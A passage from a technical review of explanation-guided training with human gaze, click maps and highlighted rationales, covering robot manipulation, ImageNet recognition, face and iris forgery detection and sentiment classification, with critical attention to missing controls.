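*G* is a gaze map over the patches of an image, and *S* is the model's attention to the same patches when it processes the instruction. The sum is zero if the two maps match, and grows when the model gives too little attention to patches with high gaze. On LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated test with ten arrangements of objects, success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. The gaze maps came from a network that predicts where people would look in a video, not from recordings of people's eyes. In a separate check with an eye tracker, the 32 patches with the highest predicted gaze overlapped by 68.6% with the 32 that people looked at most.

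In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used the same loss with recorded gaze. They tracked the eyes of 20 people who operated a real robot through its cameras, producing 12,000 demonstrations. For LIBERO-Spatial, where participants only watched demonstrations on a screen, the success rate rose from 57.9% to 69.6%.

In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on camera images with a crosshair marking where the operator was looking. When the robot works alone, a small network predicts where an operator would look, and the crosshair marks that point instead. Across six real tasks, the success rate rose from 26.3% to 56.0%.

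The controls differ from one experiment to another. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Experiment | No gaze | Gaze | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pani and Yang, LIBERO-Spatial | 85.9 | 95.5 (predicted) | Even attention 57.1; a different gaze predictor 86.3 |
| Pani and colleagues, LIBERO-Spatial | 57.9 | 69.6 (recorded) | None |
| Pani and colleagues, six real tasks | 59.5 | 73.5 (recorded) | Even attention 49.5; central attention 55.5; predicted gaze 67.2 |
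| Zhou and colleagues, catching a ball | 14 | 52 (predicted from recordings) | Random crosshair 10; ball's current position 12; ball's future position 38 |

Neither LIBERO-Spatial experiment reports a control with random gaze, shuffled gaze or object masks. Uniform attention is a weak substitute because it trains the model to spread its attention over the whole image, and the drop from 85.9% to 57.1% mainly shows that this is harmful. Object masks would be the most useful control, and a simulator can supply them exactly. If a mask of the bowl and the plate worked as well as gaze, the gain would come from showing the model where the objects are, and eye tracking would be unnecessary. Without that comparison, the rise from 57.9% to 69.6% shows that the training helped, but not that human gaze was the reason.

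It is puzzling that DeepGaze, a different gaze predictor that works from single pictures instead of video, gave only 0.4 points more than no gaze. Pani and Yang conclude that the accuracy of the gaze matters. But most of their 9.6-point gain came from two of the ten arrangements. Success rose from 50% to 100% with the bowl next to the plate, and from 70.3% to 100% with the bowl on the wooden cabinet. It did not change in four arrangements and fell in two. Even using attention as the target, which was very harmful overall, raised success next to the plate to 70.7%, so the ordinary model seems to have had a particular problem there that more than one kind of target could reduce.

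LIBERO-Spatial is also a poor test of whether a robot looks for the object in the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5, a widely used model, still succeeded 47.8% of the time when every instruction was replaced with a generic one such as "do something". Presumably, the layout of the scene was enough to suggest the task.

Both baselines could also be improved without gaze. The gaze-trained model in *GazeAct* scored 16 points below Pani and Yang's model without gaze. *AVA-VLA* (2025) reports an average of 98.0% across the LIBERO tests with attention learned without gaze, and *MaskWAM* (2026) reports 98.4% with training to predict object masks. These systems differ in too many ways to compare their training targets directly, but their results make it more important to test gaze on a strong model.

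The real-robot experiment in *GazeAct* is better evidence. Central attention did worse than no gaze, so the tendency to look at the middle does not explain the improvement. Recorded gaze beat predicted gaze on all six tasks, although predicted gaze provided more than half of the 14-point gain. Some of the "recorded" targets were not recorded directly. An operator saw one camera view at a time, so Pani and colleagues had to infer the matching location in the other views. On five tasks, they found a match for 71.0% of the right-wrist images and 79.4% of the left-wrist images, and used a central blob for the rest.

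Zhou and colleagues found less benefit when they independently tested the loss on their own tasks with recorded gaze. Average success rose from 26.3% to 33.3%. The loss helped on four tasks but lowered success from 42% to 20% at folding a towel and from 16% to 8% at clearing a table. Its strength, λ, may partly explain the smaller benefit, since they kept the value from the original study. Pani and Yang had found that increasing λ tenfold reduced the average gain across four LIBERO tests from 8.8 points to 0.2, and that a very large λ halved the success rate.

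### Looking at the place to act

Gaze may help robots more than vision-language models because people often look where the hand has to go. When an operator looks at a cup handle before grasping it, their gaze falls close to where the robot should grasp, so it works more like an additional label for the action than a judgment about evidence. In a question about a chart, gaze can show that the legend and the axis are relevant, but the model still has to read them correctly to get the number.

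Gaze also gives this label early. In Zhou and colleagues' table-clearing task, the operator's gaze settled near the next object a median of 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed, and near the place to put it 0.9 seconds before the gripper opened. A demonstration usually has one instruction for hundreds of images, so a model trained without gaze has to infer from the movements which object matters at each moment.

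The ball-catching experiment tests this idea directly. A crosshair on the ball worked no better than having no crosshair, even though it was on target in 94.5% of the images checked. A crosshair on the ball's expected position about half a second later raised success to 38%, and one at the predicted gaze location raised it to 52%. Information about where the ball was going helped, and a mask of the ball would not supply it.

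However, gaze may not contain much beyond that. The two best methods made 26 and 19 catches in 50 attempts each, a difference that could easily be chance. The calculated position wasn't entirely independent of gaze, because Zhou and colleagues had used the recordings to decide how far ahead to look. They also trained only one model for each condition.

Another advantage of the crosshair over an explanation loss is that it still supplies information while the robot works. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from a trained model during a bowl-stacking task, success fell from 72% to 58%, still well above the 38% of a model trained without gaze. *Gaze2Act* (2026) uses a person's live gaze to select the object and the point of contact, with an instruction as general as "handover the outlined object". Because gaze is part of the command in that system, the robot's success would not show that recorded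 gaze is a good training target.

Even in manipulation, where people look depends on how researchers collect the data. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that the device people use to demonstrate a task changes where they look, which affects the performance of models trained on their gaze. For example, an operator who switches between camera views may look at different things from someone who reaches for a cup directly.

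*ActGaze* (2026) avoids the problem by deriving "gaze" from the robot. It changes parts of the image, measures which changes alter the model's planned movements, and trains the model to look at those parts. This is close to the repainting method of Jojic and colleagues and has a similar weakness. The quality of the targets depends on the model that produces them, and in *ActGaze* they were unreliable until the model had learned the task from ordinary demonstrations.

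## Object recognition: training on the parts people click

In object recognition, a network only has to name the main object in a photograph. Annotators have no question to misread, so one might expect them to agree more readily on the evidence. The task also has one of the largest collections of evidence annotations, almost half a million click maps, because researchers turned annotation into a game.

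### A human partner, then a neural network

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version of the game, Clicktionary, which paired two people online as teacher and student. The teacher saw a photograph and painted over it with the mouse. The student saw only the painted patches, on an otherwise blank square, and typed guesses until one was right. The fewer patches a pair needed, the better its score. Once the teacher had started, new patches kept appearing under the cursor, each close to the last. This stopped teachers from scattering dots over the picture or drawing a shape that gave the answer away.

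Pairing up players limited Clicktionary to a few hundred photographs. ClickMe replaced the student with VGG16, a neural network for image recognition, so that people could play alone. Linsley and colleagues collected 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs from 1,235 players, an average of only 2.4 maps per photograph. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The name of the category appeared above the picture, so players were justifying an answer they already had, like the workers who made VQA-HAT. The dataset includes maps from all rounds, although the network recognised the object in only about half of them.

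Two players' maps for the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different photographs. The 0.18 comes from patterns common to all the photographs, such as painting near the centre, so most of the agreement between two players is specific to the photograph.

The figures give no reason to think that a human partner made the marks in Clicktionary more consistent than those in ClickMe. When Clicktionary's players were split into two halves, the average maps of the halves correlated at 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 in ClickMe. But each half of the largest Clicktionary experiment contained 11 or 12 pairs, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.88 between averages of that size implies only about 0.39 between two single maps. The comparison is rough, partly because the ClickMe researchers blurred their maps before correlating them.

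### How much of the preference comes from the game

Players mostly painted small, distinctive parts of the object and little of the background. They favoured the faces of animals, even of snakes, where the face is hardly prominent. On vehicles they favoured the front, engines, cockpits and wheels, and on tools the working parts, such as the blade of a shovel.

These parts are informative. Linsley and colleagues flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 people, who had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each one showed an animal. People who saw the regions marked in ClickMe reached their highest accuracy once 6% of the picture's pixels were visible. A second group, who saw the regions marked in SALICON, needed the whole picture to do as well. The test is coarse, though. A face is enough to tell that a picture shows an animal, but ImageNet networks also have to tell one breed of dog from another,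 and Clicktionary accepted "dog" for a border collie.

The rules of both games also push players towards marking small parts. The partner starts with a blank square, so a patch of sea is a poor first clue to a speedboat, although it would help someone who could already see half the boat. Players earn points for speed, so they stop once the partner has seen enough, and having to paint continuously makes it awkward to mark two distant parts. In Clicktionary, the pairs who needed the fewest patches made the most concentrated maps and agreed most with one another. The maps are therefore closer to DeYoung and colleagues' sufficient rationales than to their comprehensive ones.

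Linsley and colleagues checked whether ClickMe players had learned which parts the network responded to, and found no sign of it. The 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.64% of their first rounds and 53.61% of their later ones, and the average player saw far fewer pictures than there were categories. On ten pictures used in both games, the maps correlated at 0.59. These results make it unlikely that players adapted to the network, but they can't reveal a bias that comes from rules the games share. A better test for that bias would be to ask players to mark everything that would help recognition, with no time limit or score.

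### More accurate networks, less human-like gradients

Fel and colleagues compared the ClickMe maps with the gradients of 84 networks trained on ImageNet. DenseNet121 was the most human-like, at 38% of the human ceiling. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment with people fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached 22% of the ceiling, the same as BagNet33, which is 63% accurate. Half of the 84 networks matched the human maps no better than the average click map did.

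The ranking may depend on the use of gradients. One of the networks, a vision transformer (ViT), cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another through attention. Its gradients reached 28.7% of the ceiling, a raw correlation of about 0.19. Its attention correlated with the click maps at 0.393, higher than any of the 84 gradient scores.

Fel and colleagues also ran a behavioural test that needs no attributions. They had 199 people and the networks decide whether a picture showed an animal when only part of the region marked in Clicktionary was visible, and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the region appeared. The more accurate networks again behaved less like people. Across networks, the behavioural score correlated at 0.51 with alignment to ClickMe maps, but its correlation of 0.21 with alignment to Clicktionary maps was not statistically significant. So a network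 whose gradients resemble human clicks does not necessarily use the clicked parts as people do.

### The neural harmonizer

To make networks more human-like without losing accuracy, Fel and colleagues designed an explanation loss called the neural harmonizer. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel, which gives an attribution map.
2. Make a series of smaller, blurrier copies of this map and of the human map. If the network responds to a spot a few pixels away from the clicks, the two maps disagree at the finest scale but match at the coarser ones.
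3. Rescale every copy to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Replace all negative values with 0, which leaves only the above-average parts.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each scale and add up the distances.

In symbols, with *g* for the network's map, *h* for the human one, *P*ᵢ for the copy at scale *i*, *z* for the rescaling and a plus sign for the removal of negative values:

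$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(h))^{+} \big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Suppose a map has four cells, with human weights of 0, 0, 2 and 6 and network gradients of 1, 3, 1 and 3. After steps 3 and 4, the human map is 0, 0, 0 and 1.63, and the network's is 0, 1, 0 and 1. The distance between them is 1.18. Most of it comes from the second cell, which the network uses but nobody clicked. The third cell becomes 0 in the human map because its weight was only average.

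A network can lower Ross and colleagues' penalty by becoming less sensitive to the marked features. Step 3 gives every map the same spread, so a network can't lower this loss that way. It has to move its sensitivity towards the clicked parts. Above-average sensitivity anywhere else adds to the loss, even on parts of the object that nobody happened to click.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on all of ImageNet, applying the extra loss only to photographs with click maps. The ViT's alignment with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, and its accuracy rose by about four points. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but gained almost no accuracy, so better alignment does not reliably improve recognition.

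A second attribution method shows much less change, as it did for Ferreira and colleagues' sentiment classifier. The ViT's attention correlated with the click maps at 0.38 after harmonization, slightly below the original 0.393. Fel and colleagues conclude that training changed how the network combines information into a decision but left its attention largely unchanged. Their behavioural test supports this: as more of the object appeared, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose in a way more like people's, although it had not been trained to do so.

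### Did the human maps cause the gain?

Fel and colleagues did not train networks on shuffled click maps or object masks, or with a comparable penalty that used no marks. The extra accuracy might therefore come from using any compact target near the middle of the picture, or from constraining the gradients in any way.

The ViT gained the most, but its baseline is the least certain. Fel and colleagues used their own training settings and checked that, without the harmonizer, these settings reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16. They report no such check for the ViT, so some of its four-point gain may come from the settings rather than the harmonizer. They also measured accuracy only on ImageNet's validation photographs, which can contain the same shortcuts as its training photographs.

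The earlier ClickMe experiment had better controls. Linsley and colleagues added to ResNet-50 an attention module that strengthens or weakens the network's response at each location, and trained the module to match the click maps. As a control, they trained it on boxes drawn around everything painted in each map. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and similarity to human maps as a share of the agreement between two players.

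| Training | Accuracy, ClickMe photographs only | Similarity to human maps | Accuracy, all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 43.6 | 71.4 |
| Attention module, no marks | 46.1 | 64.2 | 72.7 |
| Attention module, boxes | 41.9 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Attention module, click maps | 50.7 | 88.6 | 73.8 |

The click maps outperformed the boxes in both settings, so the detail inside the box apparently matters. The boxes made attention more human-like but lowered accuracy by more than four points on the smaller set, so here too more human-like attention did not bring higher accuracy. The gain from the click maps shrank from 4.6 points to 1.1 when the network trained on all of ImageNet, where only about 16% of photographs had maps.

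However, besides being less detailed than a click map, a box is larger and has hard edges, and Linsley and colleagues had chosen the strength of the loss using the click maps. They did not try shuffled maps or exact outlines of the objects. Comparing click maps with outlines would show whether clicks on a dog's face, for example, add anything to knowing where the dog is.

On photographs from another collection, the trained network's attention overlapped with the outlines of the objects by 0.26, compared with 0.03 when trained without click maps. The attention therefore transferred, but the researchers did not measure accuracy on those photographs.

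### Better features or shortcuts?

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for why the least human-like networks are the most accurate. The networks may have overtaken people on ImageNet by finding features that people don't use, in which case training on human maps could hold them back. Or they may have learned shortcuts in the dataset, which human maps could correct.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of networks, about 30% of which were as accurate as people. As accuracy increased, the networks' alignment with the click maps rose up to a point and then dropped steeply. Linsley and colleagues mention background textures, watermarks and labels among the features that accurate networks use, which sounds like shortcut learning. But they suggest that the networks' unfamiliar strategies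 could be very useful in tasks such as analysing biomedical images.

Accuracy on changed data would help decide between the explanations, since a network that relies on a watermark fails once the watermark is gone. Linsley and colleagues do not report how the click maps relate to this accuracy. They did test a related measure, how well a network predicts the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. It declined as accuracy rose, whether they measured accuracy on ImageNet or on harder versions of it. The most accurate networks have therefore probably learned more than the quirks of one test set, although the harder versions may share some of those quirks.

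The click maps cannot show whether a network relies on shortcuts, because the game discouraged players from painting the background. Water is decent evidence for a speedboat, and a network that uses it will differ from ClickMe players whether or not the water is a shortcut.

Networks can also become more human-like without being trained on human maps. In the 2025 comparison, the best-aligned network had been trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to fool it. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the architecture and data fixed and varied only the training objective, which ranged from only labelling images to only modelling which images are likely. Alignment with the click maps was highest at a mixing weight of 0.3, where labelling still dominated.

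Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to label images can rely on local texture, while one that must also model whole images has to learn shape. Part of the misalignment may therefore come from the usual training objective rather than high accuracy itself. Other kinds of human-likeness peaked at other weights, up to 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues also warn that a more human-like network may copy people's errors and biases.

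### Human guide maps and cheaper ones

Since human-like gradients don't require human maps, it is useful to compare human maps with cheaper substitutes on data that differ from the training set. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. They combined adversarial training with an explanation loss that compares the network's attributions with a guide map. Their default guide map is a greyscale copy of the photograph, on the theory that contrast tends to pick out objects. They then added random noise to it, or replaced it with maps labelled by people.

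The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained on one collection, Caltech101, and tested on three others with the same five categories. (Their caption for the guide-map comparison names a different training set, but the figures match their results for Caltech101.)

| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.1 | 34.7 | 48.0 | 36.9 |
| Gradient penalty, no map | 33.0 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 43.0 |
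| Greyscale map | 38.2 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| Greyscale map, light noise | 38.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 | 41.1 |
| Greyscale map, heavy noise | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 38.4 |
| Human-labelled map | 40.2 | 45.4 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

The human maps did best on all three collections, averaging 6.2 points above the greyscale maps and 4.5 above a penalty on large gradients that uses no map. This is more direct evidence than either ClickMe experiment provides that human marks can improve recognition on unfamiliar data. The greyscale maps did worse on average than the penalty without a map, so adding a guide map does not always help.

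Some of the improvement did not require human labels. When Chen and colleagues kept the greyscale map and calculated the attributions by a different method, the average rose to 45.1%, more than halfway to the result with human maps. They do not say whether people marked whole objects or only the parts that identify them, or how closely people agreed with each other. The comparison does not include shuffled human maps.

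Much the same research group had already tested maps made by models in an earlier paper, *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the same four collections, but with training and test photographs from the same collection. One set of maps came from Segment Anything, a general-purpose tool for outlining things in pictures. Training on these maps lowered accuracy in all four collections, by an average of 1.2 points, and training on greyscale maps lowered it in three. Hong and colleagues write that both kinds of map helped, but their figures for these collections contradict this. Segment Anything does not identify which object matters, and its outlines sometimes covered the background or almost nothing.

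Their own method, ALIGN, draws the maps with a second network, trained to find a small region that is enough for the classifier to name the object and that the classifier can't name it without. In effect, this builds a removal test into the training. ALIGN raised average accuracy by 0.5 points over training without a guide map. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, its accuracy averaged 65.9% over the 12 possible pairs, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training.

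The two papers report different baselines, however. For ordinary training on Caltech101, the average over the other three collections is 44.2% in Hong and colleagues' results and 36.9% in Chen and colleagues'. This 7.3-point difference is larger than the 6.2-point difference between human maps and greyscale ones. Repeated training runs would show how much of the gain from human maps can be reproduced.

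## Fake faces and irises: a reported gain on unfamiliar attacks

A system that checks faces or irises has to detect forgeries unlike any in its training data, because people keep inventing new ones. In what researchers call a presentation attack, someone might hold a printed image of an eye up to an iris scanner, or wear a glass eye or a patterned contact lens. Forgers can also use generative adversarial networks, neural networks that produce realistic pictures, to make faces of people who don't exist.

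Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues applied an explanation loss to detecting fake faces in *CYBORG* (2021) and extended it to irises and chest X-rays in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024). They argue that a network with few training images will learn shortcuts. Nobody can collect examples of attacks that don't exist yet, but people can direct the network to features that should still be useful when a new attack appears.

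### Marks from people who were often guessing

For the face data, 363 workers on Mechanical Turk saw a real face next to a synthetic one. They had to say which was real, or which was fake, and highlight the regions that supported their decision. Unlike the ClickMe players, they did not know the answer. They made 10,750 judgments of 1,000 pairs and were right 69.2% of the time. In an earlier experiment without highlighting, people were right half the time, which is no better than chance. Boyd and colleagues credit the highlighting, which made people spend longer on each pair, but the two experiments had different workers.

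The researchers kept only the marks from correct judgments, which left 1,821 images with human maps. But if workers either noticed a real clue or guessed at random, 69.2% accuracy means they noticed a clue in about 38% of pairs and guessed correctly in another 31%. Nearly half of the remaining marks would then come from lucky guesses.

A group of 150 students and staff at the University of Notre Dame, none of them trained in the task, marked the 765 iris images, with about five people marking each image. They classified each iris as genuine or as one of seven abnormal types, such as printouts, diseased eyes and the eyes of dead people, and highlighted at least five regions. Mistaking one abnormal type for another still counted as correct. About three quarters of the training images are abnormal, so guessing any abnormal type would usually have counted as correct.

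Boyd and colleagues report no coefficient of agreement for either dataset. They averaged the marks on each image and argue that low agreement may only mean that people found different features useful. That is possible, as with the cat's face and tail, but without measuring agreement, it is hard to tell whether people marked different useful features or guessed.

### The CYBORG loss

For one training image, the loss is

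$$(1-\alpha)\,D\big(s^{\text{human}},\,s^{\text{model}}\big)\;-\;\alpha\log p,\qquad s^{\text{model}}=\sum_n w_n f_n$$

where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct class. The network's map is a class activation map. Each *f* is a grid from the last convolutional layer that records where one learned pattern appears in the image, and *w* is that pattern's weight in the decision. *D* measures the difference between the two maps after scaling both to run from 0 to 1. As with the neural harmonizer, a network therefore can't lower the loss simply by becoming less sensitive everywhere. The grid is coarse, with only 7 by 7 cells in ResNet50 for images of this size, so much of the detail in the marks disappears before the comparison.

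At α = 1, the loss is the same as in ordinary training. In 2021, Boyd and colleagues used squared differences and set α to 0.5. In 2024, they tried 20 values of α and five measures of difference, and kept the combination that performed best on validation images for each network and task.

### Results and controls

Boyd and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image. Random guessing would score 0.5. They trained three common networks ten times each in every condition. The table averages the 2024 results across the networks.

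| Target for the network's map | Faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.536 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| Human maps | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.757 |
| Human maps, one setting for everything | 0.621 | 0.911 | 0.752 |
| Automatic mask of the face, iris or chest | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.741 |
| Automatic mask of eyes, nose, mouth and similar features | 0.661 | – | – |
| Random noise | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.716 |
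| Inverted human maps | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.498 |
| Central blob | 0.729 | 0.863 | 0.734 |

The human maps beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of network and task, by more than the spread between runs. (The X-ray maps came from radiologists' eye movements.)

On faces, however, a plain blob in the middle of the picture beat the human maps with all three networks. Boyd and colleagues explain that they had aligned and cropped the faces, so the blob covered much the same features as people had marked. Automatic masks of those features produced nearly four fifths of the gain, and random noise almost half. With one network, Inception, noise scored 0.675 against 0.704 for the human maps, although Boyd and colleagues write that noise came nowhere near the human maps. Inverted maps did better than ordinary training on faces with two of the three networks, which contradicts the paper's statement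 that such maps did worse in every task. The face results are therefore weak evidence that marking individual images helps, and they partly resemble the random-map result in visual question answering.

The iris results are much better evidence. The human maps beat every control with every network, while inverted maps and the central blob did worse than ordinary training. The iris is always in roughly the same place, but the sign of a forgery may be anywhere in the picture, so marks on the particular image can add something. Boyd and colleagues had also tried blurring whatever people left unmarked, which averaged 0.888 on irises, the same as random noise. They did not try shuffled maps.

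Training on human maps also made the networks more consistent. The spread in AUC across the ten runs fell in eight of the nine combinations, for example from 0.050 to 0.013 for DenseNet on faces. The networks' activation maps also looked alike across runs and resembled the human maps, but this is less informative because it mainly shows greater plausibility.

ResNet50 also overfit less when trained with the marks. It soon classified almost all the training images correctly with or without them, but with them it was more accurate on validation images throughout training. For faces, the validation fakes came from the same generators as the training fakes, so this comparison doesn't show that the marks help the model detect fakes from new generators.

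### How detailed the marks need to be

Crum, Webster and Czajka (2024), in *Grains of Saliency*, simplified the averaged human maps to test how much their detail mattered. One version was a plain area covering everything anyone had marked, and another was a box around that area. The table gives the average AUC of three networks.

| Marks | Irises | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.549 |
| Box | 0.887 | 0.589 |
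| Plain area | 0.910 | 0.598 |
| Averaged human map | 0.898 | 0.629 |
| Automatic mask | 0.885 | 0.526 |

For irises, the plain area worked better than the averaged map, so knowing how many people had marked each spot apparently didn't help. The box was no better than having no marks. For faces, the best level of detail depended on the network, and Crum and colleagues caution that the differences may not be statistically significant.

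The averaged maps raised the iris score by only 0.012 here, compared with 0.041 in the 2024 results above. Both experiments used the same kinds of network, 765 training images and the same competition test, but Crum and colleagues kept α at 0.5. Much of the larger gain apparently depends on tuning the loss.

Crum and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the human maps and used it to mark a second set of about as many images. Detectors trained on the network's plain areas scored 0.960 on irises, compared with 0.910 for those trained on the plain areas people marked. They suggest that the network added useful information of its own. But the two groups of detectors also learned from different images, and there is no result for detectors trained on the second set without marks, so the images may account for some or all of the difference. On faces, the imitated maps did no better than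 the best human ones.

*Teaching AI to Teach* (Crum, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) aims to make a few hundred human maps enough for a large training set, which could be possible if imitation works. Human marks may not even be necessary. *What's Old is New Again* (2026) derives maps from dimensionality reduction, a family of statistical methods that summarise the main ways images vary. It reports better results than ordinary training in all five tasks, and in some cases better results than the best existing maps.

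### Small training sets

Human marks might help in this field mainly because training images are scarce. Boyd and colleagues tested this by adding labelled images to ordinary training to see how many it needed to match networks trained on human maps. It needed 2.4 to 2.6 times as many images for irises and 5.3 to 6.1 times as many for X-rays. For faces, it still fell short with ten times as many.

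When training data is plentiful, human marks can have very little left to improve. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on 20,000 iris images and tested it on familiar types of attack. When set to reject 1% of genuine irises, it missed fewer than 1% of the attacks. Marks may still help when data is plentiful, though. In *Saliency-Guided Training for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Webster and Czajka (2025) collected 800 marked fingerprints from 50 people and report that guided training helped with both small and large training sets.

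### Shortcuts outside the marked region

More images won't remove a shortcut if they come from the same sources, which may be why adding images helped so little with faces. The 2021 results for individual generators suggest what the shortcut was. The table gives the average AUC of four networks.

| Generator of the test fakes | Ordinary training | Human maps | Ordinary training, seven times the data |
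|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| StyleGAN | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Boyd and colleagues describe all six generators as absent from training, but about half of the training fakes came from StyleGAN2. The human maps helped most with StyleGAN2 and its close variant. They also helped considerably with ProGAN and StyleGAN3, which were not in the training data, but the networks still performed at chance on StarGANv2.

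Ordinary training did almost as badly on StyleGAN2 as on ProGAN, so unfamiliar generators can't have been the main difficulty. Much of the difficulty probably came from the real photographs. Those used in training apparently came from a collection of frontal portraits, while 70% of those in the test came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. StyleGAN2 had learned to imitate the same Flickr photographs. So during training, a face that looked like a Flickr picture was usually fake, and a network that learned this would mistake many real test faces for fakes.

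Human marks could correct such a shortcut if it lay in the background or hair. The central blob's success fits this explanation. But the automatic face mask also excluded the background, hair and neck, and it helped much less, so part of the problem may lie within the face, in the lighting or the sharpness of the skin. Boyd and colleagues could have tested the explanation directly by replacing the backgrounds or taking the real training faces from Flickr, but they did not.

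### Attacks left out of training

The marks might also help by pointing to signs that new types of attack share with old ones. The 2024 iris test did not isolate this effect because some of its attack types, such as the eyes of dead people, were also in the training set. Dowling and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested it directly with the same 765 images. They trained the network without one of the seven abnormal types, tested it on that type, and repeated this for each of the others, with 12 runs per type. The table gives the average share of attacks the network missed when set to reject 1% of genuine irises.

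| Training | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| No marks | 77.8% |
| Automatic iris masks | 78.9% |
| Hand-drawn marks | 80.3% |
| Hand-drawn marks, blurred to be as diffuse as gaze maps | 78.9% |
| Gaze, whole viewing | 68.9% |
| Gaze, first impression, stray fixations removed | 67.1% |

The hand-drawn marks, which had worked well in 2024, produced no statistically significant improvement on any type of unfamiliar attack in any of the three versions that Dowling and colleagues tried. The best gaze maps significantly improved detection of four of the seven types and made none significantly worse. These maps reduced the share of missed printouts and artificial eyes by about 36 percentage points each, but the share of missed printouts of eyes wearing patterned lenses rose by 16 points. The experiment had no control with random, shuffled or central maps, although the earlier failure of the central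 blob makes it less likely that looking at the middle explains the gain.

Dowling and colleagues suggest that gaze captures subtle textures that people don't think to highlight. They also suspect that people marked unimportant regions because they were told to mark five. The participants differed too, since the gaze came from a mix of experts and novices, while the hand-drawn marks came only from untrained people who had classified the image correctly. Recording the gaze and the highlights of the same people, with no minimum number of regions, would separate these explanations.

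## Highlighted words in sentiment and other text classification

Researchers trained text classifiers on highlighted words about a decade before they trained image models on human attention maps. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers highlighted 1,800 of them, marking an average of between eight and nine passages in each. Under the guidelines, annotators marked words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film. They had to support the label convincingly but did not have to find every supporting passage, and they could skim the plot summary. Sample highlights included "the romance was enchanting" and "Yawn. Yawn. Yawn."

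### How far readers agree

Zaidan and colleagues also had four people highlight the same 100 reviews. The annotator who highlighted the least marked five passages per review, and the one who highlighted the most marked 11. About 80% of the first annotator's passages overlapped with the second's, but only 40% of the second's overlapped with the first's. Passages counted as overlapping if they shared even one word, and the figures are not corrected for chance. Annotators occasionally used the same passage to support opposite labels. One cited a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, and another cited part of it to justify a negative label.

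DeYoung and colleagues later hired two annotators to mark all the relevant evidence in some of these reviews, and reported a kappa of 0.71 and a token F1 of 0.80. But they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which included that annotator's own vote. With only two annotators, the majority was presumably the words both had marked. In the 20-word example near the start, A and B each marked six words and shared four, which gives a kappa of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.67. Comparing each of them with the four shared words instead raises kappa to 0.74 and F1 to 0.80. Direct agreement between the two film annotators was therefore probably a good deal lower than the published figures.

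In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues asked 332 people to label the same ten film reviews and highlight their reasons. The labels were nearly unanimous, but Krippendorff's alpha for the highlights was only about 0.3. People disagreed partly about how much to mark. Under one set of instructions, a quarter marked less than 9% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18%. They also differed over negation, complicated sentences and opinions expressed indirectly.

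The interface affected how much people marked. People who could drag the mouse across a phrase marked about 12% of the words, while people who had to click on each word marked about 5%, although they were free to mark just as much. Those who could drag tended to mark "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click tended to mark "worst movie". One reviewer wrote that the film was worth watching only if all the other films on earth had been destroyed. Most people who had to click marked only "destroyed", which would be a poor word for a sentiment classifier to learn from.

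Sullivan and colleagues tried six wordings of the instructions and found no significant difference in how much people marked. All six simply asked for words and phrases that supported the label. Instructions made a much bigger difference in Chiang and Lee's study, but Chiang and Lee changed the test workers applied and the examples they saw.

### Learning from deleted highlights

Zaidan and colleagues used a linear classifier, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. They trained it on each review together with several altered copies, each with one highlight deleted. Because a copy lacks evidence that a person found important, the classifier should be less sure about it than about the original:

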